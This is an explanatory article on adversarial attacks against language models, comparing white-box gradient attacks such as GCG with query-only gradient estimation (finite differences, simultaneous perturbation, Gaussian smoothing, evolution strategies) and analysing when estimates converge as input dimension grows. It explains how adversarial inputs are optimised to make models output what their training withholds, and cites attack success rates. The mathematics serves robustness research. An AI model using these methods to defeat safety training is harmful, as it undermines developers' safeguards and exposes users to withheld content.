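# Do query-only gradient estimates approach white-box gradients in attacks on language models as input dimension grows?

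## What are white-box and query-only attacks, and what would it mean for them to converge?

An adversarial attack on a language model is a search for an input that makes the model produce output its developers trained it to withhold. Researchers classify these attacks by the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned during training, and uses them to compute exactly how a small change to each part of the input would change the output. In a query-only attack, often called a black-box attack, the attacker sends inputs and sees only what the model returns.

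A query-only attacker can try to use the returned scores to estimate the gradient that a white-box attacker computes. Recent theory on the related problem of training models without computing gradients shows that such estimates can approach the true gradient on average as the number of dimensions grows. Whether something similar holds for attacks depends on what counts as a dimension and what "approach" means.

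### From text to a number the attacker can lower

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token has a number in a fixed list called the vocabulary. The model uses the tokens so far to compute the probability that each vocabulary entry comes next. The probability of a sequence of tokens is the product of each token's probability given the ones before it. These products quickly become tiny, so people work with log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities, which are added instead of multiplied. A token's log-probability is zero if the token is certain and becomes more negative as the token becomes less likely.

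Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) built the attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* on this quantity. They chose a short opening for the reply that agrees to the request, then tried to lower its negative log-probability, which is the attack loss. Suppose the opening has three tokens, to which the model assigns probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.04, and the loss is −ln 0.04, or about 3.22. If a changed input raised the first probability to 0.6 and left the others unchanged, the product would rise to 0.24 and the loss would fall to about 1.43. The attack relies on the model continuing to comply once it has begun by agreeing, which a low loss does not guarantee.

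Small changes to the input are made to the tokens' embeddings rather than to the token numbers, because token 501 is not a slight variation on token 500. An embedding is a list of coordinates, each of which can change by a small amount. *Prompt Embedding Inputs*, part of the documentation for vLLM, an open-source program for running language models, describes how each token number picks out a row of a learned table. This lookup is the model's first step, and the row is the embedding that the later layers compute with. In NVIDIA's documentation example for Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, each embedding has 4,096 coordinates.

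The same look-up can be written as a multiplication. A one-hot vector is as long as the vocabulary, with a 1 at the token's place and 0 everywhere else, and multiplying it by the table gives the token's row. The loss is then a function of the vector's entries, which are ordinary numbers, so it has a derivative with respect to each of them, even though only one-hot vectors correspond to real text. Zou and colleagues used these derivatives, called the token gradient, to shortlist replacement tokens in their attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG).

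### What each attacker sees

The gradient of the attack loss is the list of its derivatives, one for each input number. It points in the direction that increases the loss fastest, so an attacker who has it moves the input in the opposite direction.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three levels of access. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, can observe its internal states, and can compute the gradient of any internal or output value. The other two attackers can only query the model. One can send any input and receive the model's scores for all possible tokens, while the weakest receives only the generated text. This difference matters because estimating a gradient requires comparing losses at nearby inputs, and an attacker who sees only text has no loss to compare.

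Commercial services return something between full scores and bare text, and what they return changes over time. *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation* (Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI stopped returning log-probabilities for tokens in the prompt around September 2023 and restricted the scores further in March 2024. Users in a 2026 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, found that some GPT-5 series models and settings returned log-probabilities while others returned an error.

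Definitions of "black-box" also vary. *SoK* (2026), a review of robustness to jailbreaks, allows its black-box attacker to use surrogates, which are other models whose weights the attacker has. A surrogate's gradients can be computed exactly, but they are not the target model's gradients, so an attack that succeeds with them is poor evidence about whether gradient estimates from queries are accurate.

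Without the model's weights, the obvious way to estimate the derivative of the loss with respect to one input number is to change that number slightly, evaluate the loss again and divide the change in loss by the change in the input. Doing this for all d input numbers takes d + 1 evaluations, including one at the original input. With the weights, a computer can calculate all d derivatives in one forward pass and one backward pass. The forward pass runs the model and stores every intermediate result. The backward pass works from the loss back to the inputs, going through each link in the calculation once and using the chain rule to get each new derivative from those already calculated.

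*How to Look Inside the Black Box* (Gasnikov, Gornov and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that computing the whole gradient takes at most a constant multiple of the work of evaluating the function once, regardless of the number of inputs. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) puts the constant below 6 and typically at 2 to 3, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) puts it at about 4 to 5. The method needs extra memory, since intermediate results must be stored until the backward pass uses them. For an input of 81,920 numbers, a white-box attacker therefore does the work of a few evaluations, while an attacker who nudges one number at a time needs 81,921 queries. Each query returns a single number, the loss, whereas a gradient provides one number per input for roughly the same computation. Using random perturbations, the usual alternative to nudging coordinates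 one by one, does not by itself yield more than one number per query.

### How many numbers can the attacker vary?

The input dimension d is how many numbers in the input the attacker can vary. For a language model, d depends on where one measures it. The counts below are for a 20-token attack, the length Hayase and colleagues used, and, for comparison, an image of a common size.

| Input | Dimension | Can an outside user vary it? |
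|---|---|---|
| Embeddings of 20 tokens | 20 × 4,096 = 81,920 | Not through an ordinary text interface |
| One-hot entries for 20 tokens, vocabulary of 32,000 | 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 | Only by swapping whole tokens |
| Colour image, 224 by 224 pixels | 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 | Yes, in small steps |

The embedding count is the natural measure of input dimension mathematically, because the loss varies smoothly with those 81,920 numbers. But attackers without access to the weights can seldom set embeddings directly. OpenAI's API reference page *Create chat completion* lists text, images, audio and files as possible contents of a user's message, but not embeddings. vLLM's server can accept embeddings if its operator enables the feature, but the documentation advises doing so only for trusted users. *Soft Prompt Threats* (Schwinn, Dobre et al., 2024) therefore presents embedding attacks as a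 threat to open models, where the attacker already has the weights.

The figure of 640,000 overstates how much independent information the gradient contains. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models* (2025) treats the input as a matrix with one row per token and one column per vocabulary entry, and lets each row be any set of non-negative numbers that sum to one, so that gradient methods apply. But these rows reach the rest of the model only through the embedding table, so the 32,000 derivatives at a position follow from the 4,096 derivatives of its embedding by one matrix multiplication. A user of a text interface can replace one token with another, but can't submit a row that is 60% one token and 40% another. With 20 positions and 31,999 alternatives at each, there are 639,980 such replacements, all of them discrete jumps. Zou and colleagues observe that discrete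 tokens both limit the effective input dimension and seem to make the search computationally hard.

Of the three inputs in the table, the image is the only one where a query-only attacker can carry out the textbook procedure more or less as written. Each pixel has three colour values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the smallest possible change is about 0.4% of the range. That is close enough to continuous for estimates built on small perturbations to make sense, although a service that resizes or compresses the image will blur the smallest changes. OpenAI's interface takes images as a web address or as encoded data, so an outside user chooses the pixels.

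Much of the theory that prompts the question concerns the number of parameters, but none of these figures is that number. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) studies evolution strategies, methods that perturb a point at random and move it towards the perturbations that scored best. The paper uses them to train a model's weights, so its d is the parameter count. A query-only attacker cannot perturb the weights. *EGGROLL, Unrolled* (Kaya and Hashemi, 2026) reports related experiments with up to 14 billion parameters, about 170,000 times the embedding count in the table.

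The theorems are about functions of d variables, which could be pixels as well as parameters, but their assumptions don't carry over to inputs as easily. Sarkar and colleagues, for instance, require the length of the gradient to stay bounded as d grows, and they point out that a standard scaling of a network's initial weights ensures this. Prompts and photographs aren't scaled to meet that condition. Increasing d also means something different for inputs. More parameters usually means a larger network, while more input dimensions means giving the same network a longer prompt or a higher-resolution image.

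### Three meanings of "converge"

In the first kind of convergence, convergence on average, the bias of the query-only estimates shrinks as the input dimension d grows. The bias is the gap between the true gradient and the vector an attacker would get by averaging infinitely many random estimates. Sarkar and colleagues prove this kind of convergence, provided the perturbations shrink fast enough as d grows.

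Convergence within a query budget would mean that a single estimate, made from a fixed number of queries, gets closer to the gradient as the input dimension d grows. The error in such an estimate includes sampling error, which is the gap between an estimate from a limited number of random directions and the average of infinitely many. *A Primer on Zeroth-Order Optimization in Signal Processing and Machine Learning* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) gives an error bound for the standard estimates in which the sampling-error term grows in proportion to d and does not vanish however small the perturbations are.

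Cosine similarity is a standard measure of how close two vectors are in direction. It is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates, divided by the product of their lengths. If the true gradient is (3, 4) and the estimate is (4, 3), the sum is 12 + 12 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the cosine similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. An estimate of (6, 8) would score 1 because only direction matters, (4, −3) would score 0 because it is perpendicular to the true gradient, and (−3, −4) would score −1 because it points the opposite way. For a short step of fixed length, the drop in loss from following the estimate is the cosine similarity times the drop from following the true gradient.

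The average of a method's estimates can equal the true gradient even when each estimate is far from it. Suppose the true gradient is (1, 0) and a method returns (1, 10) or (1, −10) with equal probability. The average is exactly right, so the bias is zero, but each estimate has a cosine similarity of only about 0.10 with the gradient. A short step along one estimate therefore makes about a tenth of the progress of an equally long step along the gradient. A theorem about the average would hold for this method but would be of little use to an attacker who can make only one estimate.

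The last meaning, convergence of outcomes, is that the two kinds of attack succeed equally often, regardless of how their gradients compare. Liu and colleagues describe this kind of convergence when they write that query-only methods can be as effective as state-of-the-art white-box attacks on neural networks. Outcomes can converge even if every gradient estimate is poor or the attacker makes none. Against one defence that adds an optimised protective prompt, Nasr and colleagues reached a 98% attack success rate with a reinforcement-learning attack, which learns from scores on its attempts, and 96% with a gradient-based one. These similar rates don't measure how well anyone could estimate a gradient from queries.

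*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers commonly use white-box results to characterise the upper bound of a system's vulnerability. This is right in principle, since an attacker with the weights can also run every query-only attack, but a particular gradient attack can still fall short of the bound. Nasr and colleagues call current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommend methods that work directly on text, so a query-only attack that matches a gradient attack on text may only have matched a weak attack.

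The comparison is distorted the other way when the white-box attacker also gets a less restricted input space. Schwinn and colleagues optimised attacks for individual requests and could move embeddings to points that correspond to no token. On every model in that test, they got at least one reply without a refusal phrase for at least 99.4% of requests. Some of that success comes from the continuous space, and a query-only attack on the same embeddings would be needed to show how much comes from exact gradients.

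Success rates also depend on how replies are scored. Tan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, ran GCG on a small open model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and scored the replies in two ways. The success rate was 93.3% when every reply without a refusal phrase counted as a success, and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged whether the reply was actually harmful. If two papers use different judges, a difference of this size, about 31 percentage points, could create or hide a gap between white-box and query-only attacks.

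## How is a gradient estimated from queries alone?

An attacker estimates a gradient from queries by comparing the attack loss at nearby inputs. Methods differ in which inputs the attacker tries and how the attacker computes the gradient estimate from the losses. Below, f is the attack loss, x is the current input and g is the true gradient at x. The attacker can read the loss and change each of the d numbers in x by small amounts, as with the pixels of an image.

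### One coordinate at a time

Nudging one input number at a time, at a cost of d + 1 queries, is known as the method of forward differences. With a step of size h, the estimate for coordinate i is

[f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x)] / h

where eᵢ has a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. For a smooth loss, f(x + h·eᵢ) equals f(x) + h·gᵢ plus a curvature term of about h²/2 times the second derivative. After the division by h, the estimate is therefore off by about h/2 times the second derivative.

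The central difference, [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h, removes most of that error. The curvature term has the same sign in both losses, so it cancels in the subtraction and leaves an error of order h². The method takes 2d queries, so a 20-token attack with 81,920 embedding coordinates needs 163,840 queries instead of 81,921.

A smaller step h helps only while the losses are accurate enough. Suppose the second derivative is at most L and each returned loss is wrong by at most ε. The survey *Derivative-free optimization methods* (2019) bounds the error of a forward difference by Lh/2 + 2ε/h. This bound is smallest at h = 2√(ε/L), where it equals 2√(εL). With L = 1 and losses accurate to a millionth, the best step is 0.002 and the error is at most 0.002. If a service rounded its scores so that losses were accurate only to 0.01, both figures would rise to 0.2.

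### All coordinates at once

Spall (1998), in *An Overview of the Simultaneous Perturbation Method for Efficient Optimization*, described an estimate that takes two queries however large d is. For each coordinate, toss a coin to choose Δᵢ = +1 or −1. Then query x + σΔ and x − σΔ and compute

D = [f(x + σΔ) − f(x − σΔ)] / 2σ ≈ g₁Δ₁ + g₂Δ₂ + … + g_dΔ_d.

Dividing this number by Δᵢ gives an estimate for coordinate i, which is gᵢ plus the sum of gⱼΔⱼ/Δᵢ over every other coordinate j. Each term in that sum is another coordinate's derivative with a random sign, so the sum averages to zero over many tosses, leaving gᵢ plus a bias proportional to σ². Any single estimate still contains the other d − 1 derivatives as noise.

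Spall tested the method on a neural network with 412 weights that controlled a simulated wastewater plant. After the first few steps, it was about as accurate, step for step, as central differences. Over 80 steps it used 160 loss evaluations, while central differences used 65,920. Spall's theory for this saving applies to long runs, in which the errors of successive steps average out. Spall considered the method most effective relative to others when the measurements are noisy. With exact losses the saving can be much smaller. Nesterov (2011) showed in *Random gradient-free minimization of convex functions* that random-direction methods usually need at most d times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent, and needing the full d times as many would cancel the saving in evaluations per step.

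Spall's conditions rule out normally distributed perturbations, because a normal number can fall arbitrarily close to zero and the method divides by it. For +1 and −1, dividing and multiplying give the same result. If the attacker multiplies instead, normal numbers work too. Let u be a Gaussian direction, meaning a vector of d independent normal numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. Coordinate i of u(u·g), where u·g is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, is gᵢuᵢ² plus terms of the form gⱼuⱼuᵢ. Since uᵢ² averages 1 and uⱼuᵢ averages 0, the whole vector averages g. This gives the usual two-point estimate, averaged over N directions at a cost of 2N queries:

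ĝ = (1/N) × the sum over the N directions of u · [f(x + σu) − f(x − σu)] / 2σ.

### The gradient of a smoothed loss

The argument so far treats the loss as linear over the distance of the perturbation. Gaussian smoothing gives the exact average for any σ. The smoothed loss is F(x) = E[f(x + σu)], where E is the average over Gaussian directions u. Nesterov analysed this function in 2011, and Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) published the journal version.

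The result follows from Stein's identity, which comes from a property of the bell curve. If φ(u) is the density of one standard normal number, then φ′(u) = −uφ(u). For a smooth function h that does not grow too fast, integration by parts gives

E[u·h(u)] = ∫ u h(u) φ(u) du = −∫ h(u) φ′(u) du = ∫ h′(u) φ(u) du = E[h′(u)].

The boundary terms vanish because φ shrinks faster than h grows. With d independent coordinates, the same step applies to each coordinate while the others stay fixed, so E[u·h(u)] = E[∇h(u)]. Now let h(u) = f(x + σu). By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to u is σ∇f(x + σu). Dividing both sides by σ gives

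E[u·f(x + σu)] / σ = E[∇f(x + σu)] = ∇F(x).

The average of u·f(x + σu)/σ is therefore the true gradient averaged over the inputs x + σu, which generally differs from the gradient at x. For example, if f(x) = x³ in one dimension, the smoothed loss is x³ + 3σ²x, and its derivative is 3x² + 3σ². At x = 1 with σ = 0.5, the estimates average 3.75, while the true derivative is 3. More queries bring the attacker's average closer to 3.75, so they cannot remove the error of 0.75.

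When the loss is quadratic, its smoothed version has the same gradient, because smoothing only adds a constant. Bias appears when the curvature changes across the sampled region. Nesterov's bounds on this bias shrink to zero as the smoothing scale σ does, but they grow with the input dimension d.

Nesterov's proof differentiates the Gaussian density instead of f, so the smoothed function can have a gradient where f does not. As Sarkar and colleagues point out, f can even be discontinuous. For example, if an attacker sees only success or failure, scored 1 or 0, the smoothed score still has a gradient. The raw score is flat almost everywhere and jumps at the boundary between success and failure, so it has no useful white-box gradient for the estimates to approach.

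An attacker can also remove the bias without letting σ go to zero. *On the Optimal Construction of Unbiased Gradient Estimators for Zeroth-Order Optimization* (Ma and Huang, 2025) does this with a sequence of ever smaller steps along one direction. The exact slope in that direction equals the difference quotient at the first step plus an infinite series of corrections, each the change from one quotient to the next. The method picks one correction at random and divides it by the probability of picking it, so that on average the result equals the sum of the whole series. The basic version takes four queries. With well-chosen steps and probabilities, its variance is of the same order as that of the ordinary two-point estimate, so the sampling error remains. The method also relies on accurate losses, because small steps magnify any noise in them.

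### Why one query per direction is not enough

Stein's identity needs only one query per direction. In practice this one-point estimate varies enormously, for a reason that is clear once f(x + σu) is expanded:

u·f(x + σu)/σ ≈ u·f(x)/σ + u(u·g).

The first term contains no information about the gradient. It averages to zero because u does, but it can be far larger than the second term. With the loss of 3.22 from the earlier three-token example and σ = 0.01, the first term is 322 times a random vector. Averaging it down to a standard deviation of 0.1 in each coordinate would take (322/0.1)², or about 10 million queries. Reducing σ to lower the bias increases the number of queries needed.

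The remedy is to subtract a baseline, which is any number that does not depend on the direction u. Because u averages zero, this leaves the average estimate unchanged. The obvious baseline is f(x), which makes the one-point estimate a forward difference along u and takes one extra query for the whole batch of N directions. An opposite pair instead subtracts f(x − σu) and halves the result. Like the central difference, this removes both the constant and the curvature term, but it needs two queries per direction. In Nesterov's bounds on the average squared length of a single estimate, the part due to curvature is a quarter as large for opposite pairs as for forward differences.

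The benefit of querying in opposite pairs depends on how curved the loss is. If the loss is nearly linear over the distance σ, the second query in a pair adds little beyond what a baseline would provide, and the attacker would do better to use that query on a new direction. Kaya and Hashemi apply this idea with a leave-one-out baseline, which subtracts from each score the mean score of the other directions in the batch, so N directions require N queries. When they estimated gradients with respect to transformer weights, this baseline halved the mean squared error compared with opposite pairs for the same number of evaluations.

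One-point estimates are useful when the function changes between queries. In *Online convex optimization in the bandit setting*, Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan (2005) studied a decision-maker who faces a new cost function each round and sees its value at only one point. An attacker who can query the same model repeatedly is not limited to one point per function.

### An example in three dimensions

Let the loss be f(x) = x₁² + x₂² + x₃² and the current input be (1, −0.5, 1). The loss there is 2.25, and the true gradient is (2, −1, 2), which has length 3. Let σ = 0.1, and suppose the randomly drawn directions are u = (0.5, −1.2, 0.8) and v = (−1, 0.3, 0.6).

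For u, the two queries return 2.6533 and 1.8933. Their difference is 0.76, and dividing by 2σ = 0.2 gives a slope of 3.8. The estimate is therefore 3.8u = (1.9, −4.56, 3.04), which has a cosine similarity of 0.83 to the true gradient. For v, the queries return 2.1545 and 2.3745, so the slope is −1.1 and the estimate is −1.1v = (1.1, −0.33, −0.66). Its cosine similarity is only 0.30 because v is nearly perpendicular to the gradient.

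The average of the two estimates is (1.5, −2.445, 1.19). Its dot product with the true gradient is 3 + 2.445 + 2.38 = 7.825, and its length is about 3.106, so the cosine similarity is 7.825 / (3 × 3.106), or 0.84. The table compares this average with other estimates at the same point. All the random estimates use the same u and v.

| Method | Queries | Estimate | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
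| Coordinate forward differences, h = 0.1 | 4 | (2.10, −0.90, 2.10) | 0.999 |
| Two opposite pairs | 4 | (1.50, −2.445, 1.19) | 0.84 |
| Two directions, baseline f(x) | 3 | (1.49, −2.56, 1.33) | 0.84 |
| Two directions, leave-one-out baseline | 2 | (3.74, −3.74, 0.50) | 0.77 |
| Two directions, no baseline | 2 | (−4.14, −12.69, 17.08) | 0.59 |

Without a baseline, the estimate is about seven times too long and its first coordinate has the wrong sign. Adding 100 to the loss everywhere would make this estimate far worse but leave the other four rows unchanged.

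The coordinate method does much better here because four queries are enough to measure all three derivatives. Liu and colleagues note that, in general, coordinate differences have a lower error than random directions once the attacker can make about d queries. Random directions are useful when d is too large for that. With four queries and 81,920 coordinates, forward differences would measure three derivatives and leave 81,917 unknown.

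### Directions from a sphere

Some methods draw each direction u uniformly from the unit sphere and multiply the estimate by d. The squared coordinates of a unit vector sum to 1, so by symmetry each averages 1/d, compared with 1 for a Gaussian direction. The average of u(u·g) is therefore g/d, and multiplying by d restores g.

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan proved an exact version for perturbations of any length δ. In one dimension, the unit sphere of directions u is just the two points +1 and −1, so the average of u·f(x + δu) is [f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)]/2. The average loss over the interval from x − δ to x + δ has derivative [f(x + δ) − f(x − δ)]/(2δ), which is the same quantity divided by δ. In d dimensions, the interval becomes a solid ball whose volume is δ/d times its surface area, so the factor 1/δ becomes d/δ. The attacker queries points on the surface of the ball, and the average estimate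 equals the gradient of the loss averaged over the whole ball.

The same reported radius can describe perturbations of very different lengths, depending on a paper's conventions. A Gaussian perturbation with radius σ has length about σ√d, or about 286σ for 81,920 coordinates, while a perturbation on a sphere of radius σ has length σ. Ma and Huang use directions of length √d in their variance analysis, which makes the factor d unnecessary. That factor changes only the length of the estimate, so it doesn't affect cosine similarity or an attack that takes steps of fixed length.

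Gaussian and spherical directions are equally likely to point any way, whereas Spall's vectors of +1 and −1 always point towards the corners of a cube. Gao and Sener (2022), in *Generalizing Gaussian Smoothing for Random Search*, found advantages in directions like Spall's but left open whether the average estimate they give is the gradient of some smoothed function. Kaya and Hashemi showed that it is not always one, because the average is guaranteed to be a gradient for every finite sum of sines and cosines, at every σ, only if the distribution of directions is unchanged by rotation. This matters little when σ is small enough, since both kinds of estimate then average close to g.

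### Evolution strategies

Evolution strategies lead to the same one-point formula. Sarkar and colleagues start with a population of candidate inputs y, distributed around a mean m, and move the mean to improve the population's average score. The gradient of that average with respect to m is the expected value of each candidate's score times the derivative of the log-density with respect to m. For a Gaussian with fixed radius σ, the log-density is −|y − m|²/2σ² plus a constant, so its derivative is (y − m)/σ². Substituting y = m + σu turns this derivative into u/σ, and the gradient becomes E[u·f(m + σu)]/σ. Gasnikov and colleagues describe the evolution strategies proposed in 2017 for reinforcement learning as literally Gaussian smoothing. When these methods maximise a score instead of minimising a loss, they step in the direction of the estimate rather than against it.

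Practical versions often subtract the batch's mean score from each score and divide by the scores' standard deviation. The mean acts as a baseline, and the division changes the estimate's length but not its direction.

Other evolution strategies depart further from the formula. As Gao and Sener explain, Gaussian smoothing uses the spread of its perturbations only to estimate a gradient, while evolution strategies can also optimise the spread. Covariance matrix adaptation (CMA-ES) can make candidates vary more in some directions than in others. If it draws candidates y from a Gaussian with mean m and covariance matrix C, Stein's identity shows that the average of (y − m)·f(y) is C times the smoothed gradient. For example, if the smoothed gradient is (1, 1) and the candidates have variance 4 along the first coordinate and 1 along the second, with no correlation, the average is (4, 1). Its cosine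 similarity with the gradient is 0.86, even with infinitely many queries.

Natural evolution strategies measure a step by how much it changes the distribution of candidates, not by how far it moves the mean. For the mean of a Gaussian, this also multiplies the smoothed gradient by the covariance C. If the variance is fixed at σ² in every direction, this changes only the gradient's length. If the variance differs between directions, the step departs from the gradient's direction by design. This can help in a long, narrow valley, where the gradient points mostly across the valley but progress lies along it. A low cosine similarity with the gradient therefore does not by itself show that the method is making poor progress.

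## Does the average estimate approach the true gradient as dimension grows?

The average estimate approaches the true gradient as the input dimension d grows if the perturbations shrink fast enough. The shrinking causes the convergence. Sarkar and colleagues proved what rate of shrinking is sufficient in an analysis presented in 2026 at ICML, a machine-learning conference. If the attacker instead keeps the smoothing radius σ fixed, adding dimensions can move the average estimate further from the gradient. These results are for the average of infinitely many estimates, so they exclude sampling error.

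### Why perturbations get longer

A Gaussian perturbation σu adds an independent random number to every coordinate. The squared length of u is the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal numbers. Each square has mean 1 and variance 2, so the sum has mean d and standard deviation √(2d). The length of u is therefore about √d, and its standard deviation stays near 0.7 however large d is. With 81,920 coordinates, nearly all perturbations have lengths between 284σ and 288σ. The Gaussian annulus theorem describes this concentration in a thin shell.

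By Stein's identity, the average estimate equals the average of the true gradient over the perturbed inputs. In high dimensions, almost all of those inputs lie at a distance of about σ√d from the current input. With σ = 0.01, the distance is 0.1 at d = 100 and 10 at d = 1,000,000. The attacker has to reduce σ in proportion to 1/√d to keep the distance constant.

### The convergence theorem

The theorem considers a sequence of losses, one for each d, and puts conditions on them whose constants may not depend on d. Within a ball of fixed radius around the current input, the loss must have a continuous gradient that satisfies

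|∇f(x) − ∇f(y)| ≤ L|x − y|^α

for some α above 0 and at most 1. With α = 1, the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, and smaller values of α allow sharper changes over short distances. Outside the ball the loss can have kinks and jumps, but the loss and its gradient may grow no faster than some fixed power of the distance from the origin. The length of the current input and the length of its gradient must also stay bounded as d grows.

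Sarkar and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, if σ√d shrinks to zero, the bias is at most of order (σ√d)^α and therefore also shrinks to zero. The proof mainly relies on comparing gradients inside the ball, where the gradient at x + σu differs from the gradient at x by at most L(σ|u|)^α. Since |u| is about √d, the average difference is at most about L(σ√d)^α. A perturbation leaves the ball only if it is much longer than usual, and the probability of this falls exponentially in 1/σ². The growth condition keeps these rare perturbations from contributing much, even if the loss jumps outside the ball.

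Some losses reach this rate, so no proof can improve on it without further conditions. One example is f(x) = a·x + ½(x₁|x₁| + … + x_d|x_d|), whose derivative in coordinate i is aᵢ + |xᵢ|. At the origin the true derivative is aᵢ, but the average of |σuᵢ| is about 0.8σ, so every coordinate of the average estimate is too large by that amount. The bias therefore has length about 0.8σ√d. With σ = 0.01, that is about 0.08 at d = 100 and 8 at d = 1,000,000.

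### Three ways to choose the radius

Smoother losses have a smaller bias at small radii, and for cubic polynomials it has an exact formula. Let cᵢⱼₖ be the third derivative of the loss with respect to coordinates i, j and k. Coordinate k of the bias is

(σ²/2) × (c₁₁ₖ + c₂₂ₖ + … + c_ddₖ).

Smoothing leaves the gradients of the linear and quadratic parts unchanged, so the bias comes only from the cubic part. In that part's gradient, uᵢuⱼ averages to 1 if i = j and 0 otherwise, so d terms remain in the sum. If these terms are of similar size and share a sign, the bias grows like σ²d.

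The function f(x) = x₁ + ½x₂|x|² has a true gradient at the origin of 1 in the first coordinate and 0 in all others. For k = 2, coordinate x₂ contributes 3 to the sum and each of the other d − 1 coordinates contributes 1, for a total of d + 2. The average estimate is therefore correct in every coordinate except x₂, where its error is σ²(d + 2)/2. The table gives this error for three rules for choosing σ, all of which start from σ = 0.01 at d = 100.

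| Rule for the radius | d = 100 | d = 10,000 | d = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.01 | 0.0051 | 0.50 | 50 |
| σ = 0.1/√d | 0.0051 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 |
| σ = 1/d | 0.0051 | 0.000050 | 0.00000050 |

These rules illustrate the three regimes that Sarkar and colleagues distinguish. When σ√d shrinks to zero, as with σ = 1/d, the average estimate converges to the gradient. When σ√d stays constant, the average estimate converges to a vector that can still depend on third and higher odd derivatives. When σ√d grows, as with a fixed σ, the bias can grow without limit.

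In the fixed-radius row, the cosine similarity between the average estimate and the true gradient falls from almost exactly 1 at d = 100 to 0.89 at d = 10,000 and 0.02 at d = 1,000,000. Sarkar and colleagues note that people often absorb σ into the step size and tune the result for stability. A smaller step can keep such an update from diverging but cannot correct its direction.

For a smooth loss in any fixed dimension, the bias vanishes as σ goes to zero. The theorem therefore describes how much faster σ must shrink to offset the effect of added dimensions, and does not show that adding dimensions reduces the bias.

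### When extra dimensions do no harm

The rates above are worst cases. The bias is zero for quadratic losses, and it can be independent of d for other losses too. For example, f(x) = x₁ + x₂³/6 has only one non-zero third derivative, the one in x₂, and its bias at the origin is σ²/2 whether d is 2 or a million. Sarkar and colleagues describe cubics whose third derivatives sum to zero as the only exception to divergence. That claim is too strong, because the third derivatives here sum to 1 and the bias still doesn't grow with d. For the bias to grow like σ²d, the number of coordinates involved in the curvature has to grow with d. If the loss varies along only k directions, perturbations in the other directions don't change it, and the bias depends on k instead of d.

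Extra dimensions can even reduce the bias. Suppose a service shrinks each uploaded image by averaging blocks of k by k pixels before the model processes it. Averaging k² independent perturbations divides their standard deviation by k, so the model receives perturbations of radius σ/k. If the bias is proportional to the square of the radius, doubling the width and height of the uploaded images cuts the bias, relative to the gradient's length, to a quarter. The added pixels are redundant, since the loss still depends on the same small image.

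### How far can the radius shrink?

An attacker who receives inexact losses cannot make σ as small as the theorem requires. Berahas, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Comparison of Gradient Approximations in Derivative-Free Optimization*, bounded the bias of Gaussian smoothing when each returned loss is wrong by at most ε. If the gradient changes by at most L per unit of distance, the bias is at most

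√d·Lσ + √d·ε/σ.

The √d·Lσ term in the upper bound is the rate Sarkar and colleagues give for α = 1, so it was already known in 2019. They extended it to losses with jumps outside the ball and found functions that reach it.

As with forward differences, errors in the loss limit how small a useful step can be. The best radius, σ = √(ε/L), gives an error bound of 2√(dεL), which grows like √d. With L = 1 and losses accurate to a millionth, the bound is 0.02 at d = 100 and 0.57 at d = 81,920. If the losses are accurate only to 0.01, the bound at d = 81,920 is 57, which guarantees nothing about a gradient of length 1. These bounds also describe worst cases, because random errors unrelated to the perturbation average out over infinitely many estimates.

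Rounding errors may not average out. At d = 81,920, the rule σ = 0.1/√d gives a radius of about 0.00035. If the gradient has length 1, a perturbation of that radius typically changes the loss by about the same amount. If a service rounds the loss to two decimal places, most perturbed losses round to the same number, and if all of them do, the average estimate is exactly zero.

Image formats limit how small a perturbation can be. On a scale from 0 to 1, changing all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image by the smallest step, 1/255, moves the image a distance of about 1.5. For a 1,024 by 1,024 image, the distance is about 7. An attacker who perturbs every value therefore can't make σ√d shrink as resolution increases. Changing only a few values at a time gives shorter perturbations, but they aren't Gaussian, so the theorem as stated doesn't apply to them.

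### Low-rank perturbations

Sarkar and colleagues developed their theory for EGGROLL, a method whose perturbations are not Gaussian either. To save memory and computation, EGGROLL perturbs a weight matrix by a product ABᵀ/√r, where A and B are random matrices with r columns each. The rank r can be as low as 1. Each entry of the product has variance 1 and is uncorrelated with the others, but the entries are not independent, and Stein's identity no longer guarantees that the average estimate equals the gradient of the smoothed loss.

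The average still converges to the true gradient at any fixed rank, including rank one, but the condition on the radius σ can be much stricter. Let M be a bound on how fast the second derivatives of the loss change. Sarkar and colleagues require M(σd)² to shrink to zero, in addition to σ√d. If M stays constant, σ must shrink faster than 1/d, not just 1/√d. They argue that M falls as networks get wider, as 1/√d or 1/d depending on the architecture, which would reduce the error to order σ²d^(3/2) or σ²d, respectively.

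In September 2026, Kaya and Hashemi showed that at a finite radius σ and rank r, the average estimate is the gradient of the smoothed loss after a filter has weakened some of its components more than others. If the loss varies as a wave across the space of matrices, the wave's direction is itself a matrix, and the filter multiplies the component with singular value s by 1/(1 + σ²s²/r). With σ = 1 and r = 1, singular values of 1 and 2 become 0.5 and 0.4, so the larger component becomes the smaller one. Even with infinitely many queries, the cosine similarity between the original and filtered directions is 0.91.

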